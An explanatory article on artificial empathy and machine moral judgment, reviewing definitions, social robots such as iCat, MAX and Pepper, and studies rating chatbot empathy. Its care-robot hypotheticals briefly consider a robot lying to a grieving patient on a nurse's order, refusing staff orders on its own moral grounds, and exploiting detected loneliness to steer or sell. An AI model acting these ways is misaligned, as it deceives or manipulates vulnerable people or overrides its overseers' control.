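# Empathetic robots and machine moral judgment: can machines understand people, and will their verdicts seem right to most of us?

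## What empathy, human-centred design and moral intuition mean

Artificial empathy is a machine's ability to detect a person's emotional state and respond appropriately, whether or not the machine feels anything. Engineers have worked on it since the early 1990s, as Lim and Yalçin recount in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026). They began with robots and animated characters that had faces and gestures, and interest has since spread to chatbots that run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own. Research on machine moral judgment developed separately. It covers how machines answer when asked whether an act is right, and how their answers compare with what ordinary people think.

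Questions about empathy and moral judgment both arise when a machine looks after somebody. Suppose a care robot brings lunch to an elderly woman on a hospital ward, and she pushes the tray away. The robot has to estimate her state of mind, then coax her, leave her alone or call a nurse. Afterwards people may ask whether it was empathetic, whether it was human-centred and whether it did the right thing. A fair amount of the disagreement about such robots is about what those words mean.

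### Empathy and its relatives

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry. Psychologists now use the word so freely that Daniel Batson, in *These Things Called Empathy*, listed eight phenomena that go by the name, though only a few of them matter for robots.

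A nurse who becomes sad because a patient is sad has affective empathy, which means sharing another person's emotion. Researchers usually add that the nurse must know the sadness comes from the patient. Otherwise they call it emotional contagion, which is probably what happens when one newborn cries because another does. A widely used definition by Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer has four conditions: you are in an emotional state; it matches the other person's; observing or imagining their state caused yours; and you know that they are its source. In *Can I Feel Your Pain?*, Malinowska (2021) quotes this definition and widens it to cover bodily states such as pain.

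How closely the two feelings must match is disputed. On the psychologist Martin Hoffman's looser account, your feeling only has to suit the other person's situation better than it suits your own. The woman might cheerfully wave her lunch away because she expects to go home tomorrow. If a nurse has seen her test results and feels the sadness the woman would feel on seeing them, Hoffman's account still counts this as empathy.

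Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels, without necessarily sharing it. People do this mainly through perspective-taking, which means working out how things look to the other person. Batson's list separates two ways of doing that. The nurse can imagine how the woman feels, or how she herself would feel in the woman's bed. The woman is refusing to eat because this is when she used to eat with her husband. A nurse who can't stand the ward's soup, and who imagines herself in the bed, may wrongly conclude that the woman is refusing because of the soup.

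The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions the term "cognitive empathy" because it often covers any way of knowing another person's state, including plain inference. A robot that inferred grief from the words "recently widowed" in the woman's file would have cognitive empathy in this sense, though it would not grasp what the meal meant from her point of view.

*On the interaction of social affect and cognition* (Preckel, Kanske and Singer, 2017) describes compassion as warmth and concern for someone who is suffering, together with a motivation to help. It doesn't require feeling what the other person feels. Sharing too much of their feeling can even get in the way of helping, as when the nurse finds the woman's grief so hard to bear that she leaves the room. Psychologists call that reaction empathic distress.

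There is decent evidence that sharing people's feelings and understanding their thoughts are separate abilities. Preckel and colleagues review experiments in which volunteers watched short emotional and neutral videos of people speaking, then rated their own feelings and answered questions about what the speaker was thinking. The volunteers who shared feelings most strongly were not especially good at working out what the speakers were thinking. Clinical findings also support the distinction. People with psychopathy tend to understand others well enough while feeling little with them. Autistic people often have trouble inferring what others think, but they share feelings normally once researchers allow for difficulty in identifying one's own emotions.

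So humans, at least, can understand a feeling without sharing it. How far this applies to machines is less clear. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that a language model has no emotional machinery at all, which makes it different from a mind with blunted emotions. The psychopathy findings also point to a risk with robots. Malinowska notes that psychopaths often read other people accurately and use what they learn for their own goals. A robot that detects the woman's loneliness could use it to get her to eat or to sell her a subscription.

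### What it would take for a machine to have empathy

On a substantive reading, the care robot empathises only if it really feels something for the woman. Many researchers think this rules machines out. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) states that AI neither has empathy nor can have it, and studies whether people perceive it anyway. Lim and Yalçin leave the possibility open but show how hard it is to say what feeling would require in a machine. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and nobody supposes that it feels bad about the battery. They doubt that a table linking bad states to suitable behaviour, however long, would be enough for feeling. There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything, so the substantive reading is difficult to apply even for people who are sure it is correct.

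On a functional reading, a machine needs only to do what empathy does in people. *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (2023) divides this into lower and higher levels. At the lower level, the machine recognises an emotion, represents it internally and expresses one in return. At the higher level, it works out how an event bears on what a person wants (appraisal) and infers the person's beliefs and intentions (theory of mind). The care robot would register the turned head and the flat voice, classify them as sadness and soften its own voice. It would then have the harder task of inferring that the problem is the hour, not the food.

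"Functional" also has a weaker sense in robotics, which is easy to adopt by accident. *Emotions in Relation* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2020) applies the word to robots that give only the impression of social intelligence. A machine with large eyes and a sad tilt of the head might make the woman feel understood while detecting nothing. Making people feel understood is part of what empathy does, but the robot has still failed if she goes a week without lunch and nobody learns why.

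Damiano and Dumouchel defend a relational reading, the least familiar of these. They explain emotion through affective coordination, a back-and-forth process in which each party's expressions change how the other is disposed to act, mostly without either noticing. An emotion is a moment that stands out in this process, rather than a private event inside one person. "Sad" then works a little like "taller than", which can be true of John only in relation to someone else. At the bedside, the woman might push the tray away. The robot backs off and lowers its voice, she looks at it, it waits, and she asks for a cup of tea. On this reading, the empathy is in that sequence, and it makes no sense to look for it inside the robot. *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of sustained conversations between people and AI, takes a related view and looks for empathy in behaviour that suits its context.

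One objection is that a robot is a puppet, and nobody has a two-way relationship with a puppet. Damiano and Dumouchel accept that robots are objects and that exchanges with them are narrow and rigid. Their claim is about the exchange, and they think experiments can show whether coordination takes place with each robot. They also admit that what they call "emotions" differs from the everyday meaning of the word. They don't see this as a problem, because everyday ideas about emotion may be a poor guide to it, just as everyday ideas about physics are a poor guide to physics.

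That gives up a lot, though. If the woman asks the robot whether it is really sorry, she isn't asking how the two of them have interacted over the last five minutes. A good con man also coordinates well with his victims, so the relational reading needs something more to distinguish care from manipulation. Damiano and Dumouchel leave that to ethical study of particular cases. Choosing a definition won't settle whether empathy without feeling is worth having.

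### What "human-centred" can mean

Lim and Yalçin describe human-centred AI as a field that aims to support and empower people rather than replace them. Few people oppose that aim, perhaps because the phrase can express different demands. It can mean that designers should start from what users need rather than what the technology makes easy. It can mean that people should keep control of the machine, with the ability to see what it is doing, overrule it and switch it off. Or it can mean that the machine's conduct must meet human moral standards.

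The care robot can satisfy some of these while failing others. Suppose the woman has been losing weight. A robot built around her need for food will keep coaxing her to eat. If control belongs to her, it should stop, because she has said no. But the nurse also has a claim to control, and instructs the robot to tell the woman, falsely, that her daughter phoned and begged her to eat.

If the robot obeys, it stays under human control, and the woman may well finish her soup, which would meet a need too. But it has also lied to a grieving patient. If the manufacturer instead builds the robot to refuse such orders on moral grounds, it won't tell the lie, but it will overrule the ward's staff, which some people will find more alarming. The hospital, which bought the robot, may also have its own idea of who the user is. People therefore learn little from a company calling its product human-centred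 unless it explains which demand it means, and on whose behalf.

### Intuitions and considered judgments

Many people will object to the invented phone call before they can explain why. That reaction is a moral intuition, a judgment of right or wrong that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. A considered judgment is one a person still holds after learning the facts, hearing the objections and thinking it over.

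*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) summarises psychologists' standard account of how quick moral judgments arise, in which a fast, emotional system competes with a slow, deliberate one. The usual illustration is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. People are more willing to divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person than to push a person into its path, although one person dies either way.

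An intuition that survives scrutiny becomes a considered judgment, which can differ from the slow system's output. In this picture the slow system looks only at outcomes, but someone can reflect for a year about pushing a man off a bridge and still refuse, for reasons they can state. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), the later published version of the research, cautions that a refusal may come from emotional aversion rather than a principle, and the answer "no" doesn't reveal which.

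When people hear only that the care robot took the tray away and did nothing more, it sounds like neglect. Then they learn that the woman was lucid, that a doctor had explained the risks to her and that she had asked for an afternoon in peace. Only some of them will change their minds, but all of them will be closer to a considered judgment.

However, it matters how people come to change their moral judgments. Landes et al. (2026), who studied how people revise these judgments after advice from language models, distinguish being convinced by the model's reasons from merely deferring to it. A person who defers changes their opinion without understanding the case any better.

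### What it means for a machine's judgment to seem right

Suppose researchers ask a hundred people whether the robot should tell the nurse about the refused lunch, although the woman asked it not to, and seventy say yes and thirty say no. A machine that answers yes gives the majority's verdict, which is a verdict match. If the researchers ask the machine the same question a hundred times and it says yes about seventy times, it reproduces the spread of opinion, which is a distribution match.

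The two aims conflict. A machine that always answers yes matches a randomly chosen person's answer 70% of the time. One that answers yes at random 70% of the time matches it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Reproducing the spread of answers makes sense for a machine meant to show what a population thinks, but it is a strange policy at a bedside, where the woman's privacy would depend on chance.

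Language models have matched the direction of human opinion but not its spread. Garcia and colleagues gave the same dilemmas to thirty people and to thirty runs each of two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, since replaced by newer ones. Both the people and the models endorsed impersonal sacrifices, such as diverting a trolley, more often than personal ones, such as pushing someone. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations among the people and 12.11 for the model davinci-003. Endorsement rates can only run from zero to one, so a gap that large means the runs barely differed from each other. The researchers suspect that training towards socially accepted answers reduced the variety.

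A judgment can also seem right in the sense that people approve of it when they read it, and their approval depends partly on whether they know its source. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared replies to dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column, by the columnist and by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The study divided 642 people into three groups. In the group that saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% preferred to get advice from a human. Among those who read both replies with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's. Without labels, 46.3% did, which put GPT-4's advice narrowly ahead.

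People still guess whether a person or a machine made a judgment when the label is removed. Garcia and colleagues' readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other, and they agreed less with judgments they believed a machine had made, whether or not it had. Approval in a blind test therefore partly reflects who readers think made the judgment, although some readers may have concluded that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it.

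People can even accept a machine's verdict without giving the machine credit for it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often did this when a robot's advice matched their own thinking. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

None of this shows that a verdict is right. The seventy who want the nurse told may not know that the woman has already discussed her meals with a doctor, or they may know this and care too little about her privacy. A machine that faithfully reproduces the seventy-thirty split also reproduces any mistakes in it. Readers can also be swayed by good prose when they don't know the source, or by the source label when they do.

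Another, more general reason is that if "right" just meant "what most people approve of", it would be silly to ask whether something most people approve of is right, and it clearly isn't. Some philosophers do tie moral truth to human attitudes, but they tend to mean the attitudes people would keep after full information and reflection, rather than their quick answers to a survey.

Widespread agreement is still evidence that a moral verdict is right. If nearly everyone finds a robot's verdict on an easy case monstrous, the robot is probably the one at fault. If thirty people in a hundred dissent over a refused lunch, the majority view is much weaker evidence, and we must also decide whose intuitions should count.

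## Robots built to recognise and express emotion

An empathetic robot has to sense signals from a person, estimate the person's state, choose a response and express it. Researchers in Portugal programmed iCat, a cat-like Philips robot with a movable face, to play chess with children. As Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2014) explain in *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction*, iCat's software combines visual cues from the child with the state of the game. It estimates the probability that the child feels good and the probability that the child feels bad, but doesn't try to tell sadness from boredom.

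iCat then evaluates the game from the child's side of the board and picks one of nine facial expressions to suit. If the child seems to feel bad, it also selects some form of support, such as a hint, a compliment or a deliberately bad move. The selection takes account of earlier sessions with the same child. Finally the robot changes its face and speaks, and it may mention who won last week.

Other robots can also use a camera to track how someone sits or leans, a microphone to pick up the pitch and pace of their voice, and speech recognition to identify their words. Some systems use these signals to give the person's emotion a label, such as "sadness". Others rate it on numerical scales, often one for how pleasant the feeling is and one for arousal, or how worked up the person is. A third scale, for how much in control the person feels, helps to separate fear from anger, which are both unpleasant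 and high in arousal.

### From a signal to an emotion

Appraisal models derive an emotion from how an event affects someone's goals. Paiva, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2018), in *Towards more humane machines*, describe a robot called Emys that plays a game in which players remove strings to win coins. Emys searches ahead through the possible moves, as a chess program does, to calculate how much each event helps or hurts its chance of winning. It then converts the result into an emotion using rules from a theory by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, in which events that help one's goals produce joy and events that harm them produce distress. If the joy is strong enough, Emys smiles and says "Great!"

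The theory also covers events that happen to other people. You are happy for a friend who wins, but you may resent a rival who does. The program therefore has to specify whose goals count and the robot's attitude towards that person.

Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal, who study empathy in humans and other animals, proposed the perception-action model, in which perceiving someone's emotional state activates a matching state in the observer. A simple robot built on this idea detects a frown and frowns back. Lim and Yalçin describe more elaborate versions, in which a controller between perception and expression can hold back the mirrored response or add reasoning about the cause. They also report that people saw basic affective empathy in the virtual character M-Path from its facial expressions alone, and that adding words made little difference.

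If a child loses her queen at chess but keeps a straight face, a robot that only mirrors her expression has nothing to respond to, while an appraisal model predicts distress from the board. If she is upset about a quarrel at lunch, the appraisal model will miss it, but the mirroring robot may not. iCat's designers used both kinds of evidence, which seems sensible.

Language models instead learn which replies tend to follow which remarks, so nobody has to write a theory of emotion into them. Bagheri (2023) notes in *A Mini-survey on Psychological Pillars of Empathy for Social Robots* that most empathy models in the older robots fit a single scenario so closely that a slight change breaks them. Language models help with this problem. If the woman on the ward says that this is when she and her husband used to eat, a language model can respond sensibly even though no engineer wrote a rule about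 widows and mealtimes. People often rate such replies as very empathetic.

Language models give engineers less control than earlier systems did. If Emys smiles at the wrong moment, an engineer can look up the value it gave to the last move and find the fault. A language model that goes straight from words to reply has no such value to check, and Lim and Yalçin note that these models lack the theoretical grounding of earlier systems. A robot also has to coordinate its face, voice and body in real time, since a sympathetic look that arrives three seconds late may be worse than none.

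### How people reacted

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robotic head, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. Kismet responded to people through posture, tone of voice and facial expression, but couldn't hold a conversation. It inspired much of the later work on social robots. Breazeal argued that people's view of a social robot depends on the behaviour they can observe. Paiva and colleagues cite this claim to support giving robots emotional processes.

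The Sensitive Artificial Listener, from the European project SEMAINE, was an on-screen character that kept people talking. It analysed their video, sound and speech in real time and responded with facial expressions and short remarks. Lim and Yalçin report that users preferred the full system to a version with an expressionless face and voice, and found it more engaging and appropriate. But people may simply like an expressive listener, so a character that nodded warmly at random moments might also have done well.

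MAX, a virtual human from the University of Bielefeld, posed a harder problem because it played against the person it was meant to empathise with. In 2005 Becker, Prendinger and colleagues, in *Evaluating Affective Feedback of the 3D Agent Max*, had 32 adults, nearly all of them Japanese, play a card game against it for about ten minutes, with extra money for winning. Eight people played each of four versions:

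- One version showed no emotion.
- One reacted only to its own play.
- One also showed distress at the player's good moves, and could smile sarcastically at the player's frustration.
- One was happy for the player's progress, and looked sorry or made a calming gesture when sensors on the player's hand and cheek suggested distress.

MAX played to win in all four. It couldn't speak, so what later accounts call its "cheering" for an opponent was mostly smiling.

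Skin conductance, which rises with stress, was highest among people who played the kind version. Players also rated that version the second most irritating, after the one without emotion. Becker and colleagues concluded that being pleased for your opponent is unnatural in a competitive game. Lim and Yalçin make the slightly stronger claim that users themselves found it unusual.

The evidence for this is mixed. Skin conductance also rises with excitement, and tension in the jaw muscle, which the researchers took as a sign of unpleasant feeling, was lowest with the kind version. High arousal without unpleasant feeling looks more like fun than stress. The researchers also treated 87 moments from the games as independent when comparing them, although many came from the same player, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, the irritation ratings are consistent with the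 researchers' conclusion, and it is plausible that people find kindness from a rival irritating.

iCat was a kind opponent too, and the children seem to have liked it. Leite and colleagues had 16 pupils aged eight and nine play one chess exercise a week with it for five weeks, at their school in Portugal. In an earlier study, a version that reacted only to its own performance had lost some of the children's attention over time. With the empathetic version, ratings of attention, engagement and helpfulness were about the same in the fifth week as in the first.

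That result is encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group playing against a less empathetic iCat during the same weeks. The researchers treated overlapping confidence intervals as strong evidence that nothing had changed, but with 16 children the intervals could easily overlap even if interest had dropped. All 16 also gave the top rating to the statement that they could count on iCat, while in an American sample of older children, the average rating for friends and classmates was 2.51 out of 3. The children may have rated iCat so highly because they wanted to please adults, a tendency Leite and colleagues themselves warn about.

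The interviews are more informative. When iCat deliberately played badly to help children, they thought it had made a mistake. "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why," one said. They preferred compliments and encouragement to practical help. In an earlier study, Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) had found that empathetic behaviour improved children's view of the robot but could worsen it if designers chose the behaviour badly. This may have happened with MAX, whose players wanted the prize money. iCat's players had come to practise chess, so encouragement suited them better.

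### What the other person sees, believes and wants

In a game, a robot already knows what the other player wants, but a care robot on a hospital ward has to work out what a patient wants. Suppose a patient in its care puts her glasses on the bedside table and falls asleep, and a nurse moves them into the drawer. The patient wakes up with a book on her lap, pats the table and frowns.

The robot first works out what the woman can see. It has a map of the room and checks whether anything blocks a straight line between her eyes and each object. Her glasses are in a closed drawer, so she can't see them. To estimate what she believes, the robot keeps a second map and updates it only with events she could have witnessed. She was asleep when the nurse moved the glasses, so on this map they are still on the table. The robot's own map gives no reason for her to pat the empty table, but the second map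 lets it infer that she is reaching for her glasses so that she can read.

An appraisal model can then infer that the woman is probably mildly frustrated because something is blocking her goal. The robot tells her that the glasses are in the drawer, instead of offering sympathy as a robot that had only mirrored her frown would have done.

Engineers understand the first step best. In *Affective Developmental Robotics*, Asada describes the conventional method, in which the robot reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and then converts positions from its own viewpoint to the other person's. This requires precise measurements of the camera and the robot's joints. Asada doubts that small children do this, although by the age of two they understand that someone else may not see what they see. He suggests that they learn by reaching for things and watching a caregiver reach for the same things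 from different sides. A robot could perhaps learn in a similar way.

Beliefs and wants are harder for a robot to work out. Boukricha, Becker and Wachsmuth, in *Simulating Empathy for the Virtual Human Max*, connected MAX's emotion system to a component that reasons with beliefs, desires and intentions. But such reasoning depends on an accurate record. If the woman was half awake when the nurse opened the drawer, the second map is wrong, and so is the robot's explanation of her frown.

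### How much a face reveals

The main technical objection is that faces and voices are poor evidence of emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on facial expressions and found that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face. Adults, for example, scowl in less than a third of the episodes in which they are angry. The review also found that the same expression can have different causes, since people also scowl when they are concentrating, and that too few studies had tested whether the links between expression and emotion hold across cultures and situations.

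Suppose a patient is angry 10% of the time, and she scowls 30% of the time when angry and 10% of the time when not. In 100 observations, a robot would see about 3 angry scowls and 9 others, so a scowl would mean anger only one time in four, even if the robot's camera detected scowls perfectly.

Robots can use context as well as faces. If a visitor has just insulted the patient, the chance that she is angry might be 50% before the robot looks at her face. The same scowl then raises it to 75%. Barrett and colleagues would largely agree with this approach, since they stress context themselves, but it means that the robot infers her anger only partly from her face. Designers can also have a robot infer less from the face, as iCat's did by having it estimate only whether the child felt good or bad. A robot can also ask people how they feel, which is often the best method and needs no emotion recognition.

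Other researchers think the objection goes too far. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tend to accompany similar situations, such as weddings or sports, around the world. However, the software had learned to label expressions from English-speaking raters in India, so it measured how those raters would describe a face. The study supports some regularity in expressions across cultures, but it doesn't show that a robot can tell what an individual patient feels at a given moment.

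The European Union's AI Act largely reflects the sceptics' view. Its preamble lists the same problems with emotion recognition that Barrett and colleagues identified: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that sold schools a robot like iCat to read pupils' faces would probably break the law, although the Act exempts systems built only for scientific research. On the ward, the care robot might be allowed to read the patient's face but not the nurse's, because the ward is the nurse's workplace.

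Outside those settings, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, and whoever uses it must tell the people exposed to it. The stricter duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission interprets the ban as covering faces, voices and other biometric data but not text alone, so a chatbot that infers grief from typed messages falls outside it.

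### Acceptable to most, or right for one person

A robot can read someone correctly and still do the wrong thing. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can recognise socially acceptable behaviour from a robot's point of view. They collected 2,035 scenes, most of them computer-generated images. For each scene, models judged whether a possible next action was proper, or picked suitable places and paths in the image. At least three people labelled each action, and the majority label counted as correct. The models did worse than people, but improved when given additional social knowledge.

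They also measured how often each model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator, and adjusted one version of this score for disagreement among the annotators. When annotators split two to one, the majority answer earns full marks on the adjusted score and the minority answer earns half.

These labels reflect a narrow consensus. Fang and colleagues chose annotators with strong academic records who already knew the field. They then tested the candidates, using the candidates' own majority vote, with corrections from an expert, as the answer key, and kept the top scorers. This is a reasonable way to remove careless annotators, but it also removes careful ones who see things differently.

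Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) studied those differences in *RobotEQ 3.0*. They gave twenty people a questionnaire on personality, trust in robots, empathy and other traits, and kept the ten whose answers diverged most. Each of the ten viewed 1,800 scenes, with five acceptable actions per scene, and chose the actions they preferred. The researchers then tested how well 18 openly available models predicted these choices. Giving the models information from the questionnaire raised their scores by between 2 and 17 points out of 100.

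Those gains are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues reported whichever selection of traits worked best for each pairing of a person and a model, and some selections will do well by luck. Using the whole profile was not always best and sometimes seemed to add noise. A second method gives firmer evidence. An AI model compared mistaken predictions from 100 scenes with what the participant had chosen, and wrote down lessons. On 850 new scenes, these lessons improved the predictions of five models by a further 1 to 9 points. Watching what someone chooses may therefore be more useful than knowing their personality type.

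Both projects tested models on pictures, so they don't show how a physical robot would behave. The ten participants were also onlookers. In one scene, a wheelchair user makes their way through a crowded tourist attraction, and the model succeeds if it predicts which kind of help the participant would like the robot to give, even though the wheelchair user might want something else.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

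Robots will misjudge people, and an expressive face may make their mistakes worse. Leite and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Henriette Cramer and others, in which people watched a four-minute video of an actor playing a game with the iCat robot. Viewers trusted the robot less when its empathetic reactions didn't fit the actor's situation.

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied a robot's mistakes in face-to-face conversation. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men, and used the same words but kept still with the rest. The men chatted with Pepper, chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and Pepper tried to change their minds. It behaved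 well in two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, wandered off topic and argued illogically.

Pepper's influence over the men's choices fell by more than half once it began making mistakes, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. The expressive Pepper's mistakes also increased activity in brain areas people use to reason about other minds. The researchers think the men took these mistakes as bad manners, whereas the motionless robot just seemed to malfunction. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, also rose. Men with higher levels during the expressive robot's mistakes tended to trust it less, so the researchers suggest that the hormone was a sign of wariness.

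Accounts of the study differ on how much the robot's expressiveness reduced trust in it. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive version. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply with both versions, but that the loss affected the men's decisions only when Pepper was expressive. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, stress that errors damaged trust and influence with both versions, and that expressiveness changed how the brain processed those errors. Their account is safer to rely on because they ran the study. The chain from brain activity to hormone to distrust comes from exploratory analysis, which can't establish that one caused the next.

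The mistakes also came last in the main experiment, when the men had been talking to a robot for a long time and may have been tired of it. Topoglu and colleagues checked this by varying the order and found small effects in the same direction. All the participants were men, and none was ill, lonely or dependent on Pepper for meals. A patient who relies on a robot every day might forgive its mistakes more than they did, or be hurt more by them.

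## Chatbots whose empathy is rated above that of people

A chatbot that works only in text can't interrupt anyone or smile at the wrong moment, so it avoids some of the trouble that Pepper ran into. Recent surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. In studies, people usually rate chatbots' replies to someone in distress above those of human writers, but most people still lean towards a human when they can choose whom to hear from.

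### Rating the machine higher and choosing the human

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested whether the same people chose human or AI empathy and how highly they rated each. Participants read about an unhappy event and imagine being in it. In one example, you go to see your father, hoping to tell him at last how much you care, and find an ambulance at the house. He has died in his sleep. Participants write three words about how they feel, then choose between two decks of cards on the screen, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". The reply really does come from the source they picked. They rate it on seven-point scales for things like how empathetic it was and how comforted they feel, then go on to the next event.

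In the first two studies, participants did this 20 times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written the AI replies in advance, and five student research assistants had written the human ones. The assistants may not have been the strongest writers to compare it with. For the third study, the researchers took both the AI and the human replies from earlier work, in which the human writers were either trained crisis responders or members of the public whose replies had scored well for empathy. Half of the events in the third study were happy.

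In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives for which they would like an empathetic response, and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. Later they received replies to one situation from each source they had chosen, written by GPT-4o or by a stranger recruited online.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | Share of choices that went to humans | AI's lead in ratings (points out of 7) |
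|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Student assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders and other good writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The lead in the first study is for six ratings combined, and in the others it is for empathy. Participants also felt more "heard" by the AI in studies 2 to 4, by similar margins.

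These preferences are modest, since a participant who had no preference, or who alternated between the decks out of curiosity, would choose the human half the time. Participants also differed from one another. In the first study, 61% chose the human deck most of the time and 25% the AI deck. When the situations came from participants' own lives, 48% mostly chose humans and 26% AI. Heavy users of AI were no more drawn to the AI deck, Cameron said in the Social Science Research Institute's *Q&A* of October 2026.

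Wenger and colleagues call the result a paradox, but it is puzzling only if people choose a source of comfort by how well it writes. A parent may treasure a child's misspelt birthday card over a better one from a shop. The preference is odd here because the human was a stranger, often one who had written the reply before the participant arrived. People seem drawn to hearing from a person even when there is no relationship to protect.

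Participants rated only the replies they had asked for. Somebody who picks the AI deck for the troubles it handles well, and the human deck for the rest, will rate AI higher than if the deck were chosen at random. AI's lead also shrank a great deal, but didn't vanish, when the human writers were good at the job. So the studies support only the claim that the AI replies were more comforting than those of ordinary people writing to strangers, and slightly more comforting than those of people selected for their skill.

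### Chatbots against health professionals

The best-known results come from medicine. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the two on empathy. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher. Both exceptions were about dermatology.

Howcroft and colleagues could combine the numbers from 13 studies. The chatbots, all versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, were rated 0.87 standard deviations more empathetic than people on average, so a randomly chosen chatbot reply has about a 73% chance of being rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one. Results varied widely between studies. ChatGPT scored 2.08 standard deviations above the staff who handle patients' complaints in one study, and 0.99 below dermatologists in another.

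John Ayers and others ran the 2023 study that started this line of research. They took questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers for free, and had health professionals compare the doctors' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. A doctor who answers a stranger's question unpaid, probably between other tasks, has little reason to add a few sentences of sympathy, while ChatGPT can add them without extra effort. Length itself also matters. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher than the clinicians', but its brief ones did not.

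*AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025) argues that health systems have turned doctors into robots. Howick may be right about the working conditions, but his article says that the raters used validated tools, and the review, which he co-wrote, found only one study that did. The other 14 used improvised measures, most often a single question such as how empathetic the response was. The study with a validated questionnaire found that chatbots led by only 0.15 standard deviations, but it used just four patient emails, too few to settle the question.

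In all 15 studies, people judged written text, and none of the judges was the person who had asked for help. Still, the ratings show that readers recognise empathy in what chatbots write, and they make it hard to argue that a machine can't produce the right words. A hospital that sends its patients curt messages could learn from these ratings.

These ratings can't show whether a reply reflects an understanding of the person. The widow on the ward who says "I don't want it" at lunchtime misses her husband. One reply sympathises at length about hospital food, and another gently asks what mealtimes used to be like. A rater who sees only her words and the two replies might give both full marks, but she wouldn't.

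Rating a single exchange also misses what changes over time. A chatbot's comforting phrases may start to grate after a few days of turning up in every reply, and a patient may come to trust a nurse who was abrupt at first. Text leaves out the nurse's tone of voice, gestures and willingness to stay silent. A high empathy rating doesn't show that patients benefit, and Howcroft and colleagues say the effect on patients' health remains uncertain.

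### The same words under two labels

Nearly all of the medical raters were blind to the source, but patients usually won't be. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source matters by changing only the label on replies, across nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Those who suspected that the "human" had used AI rated the reply lower, although nobody had suggested this to them.

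The label mattered most when the reply included a claim to share the person's feelings or to care about them. When a reply mainly showed understanding, people valued it about equally under either label, according to a talk by Anat Perry, one of the researchers, reported in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026). This reaction is sensible because readers can judge from the text whether a reply shows an understanding of their situation, but a statement such as "I feel so sad for you" has value only if the writer feels that sadness.

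Adding a human to the process may not make AI advice seem more empathetic. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared advice under three labels. Readers rated advice labeled "AI" 0.27 standard deviations less empathetic than advice labeled "human", and the label "human + AI" lowered the ratings by almost exactly as much.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested the effects of a chatbot's wording and its label separately. People described a complicated situation in their lives and got a reply from a human or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, report that these two effects cancelled out when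 the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

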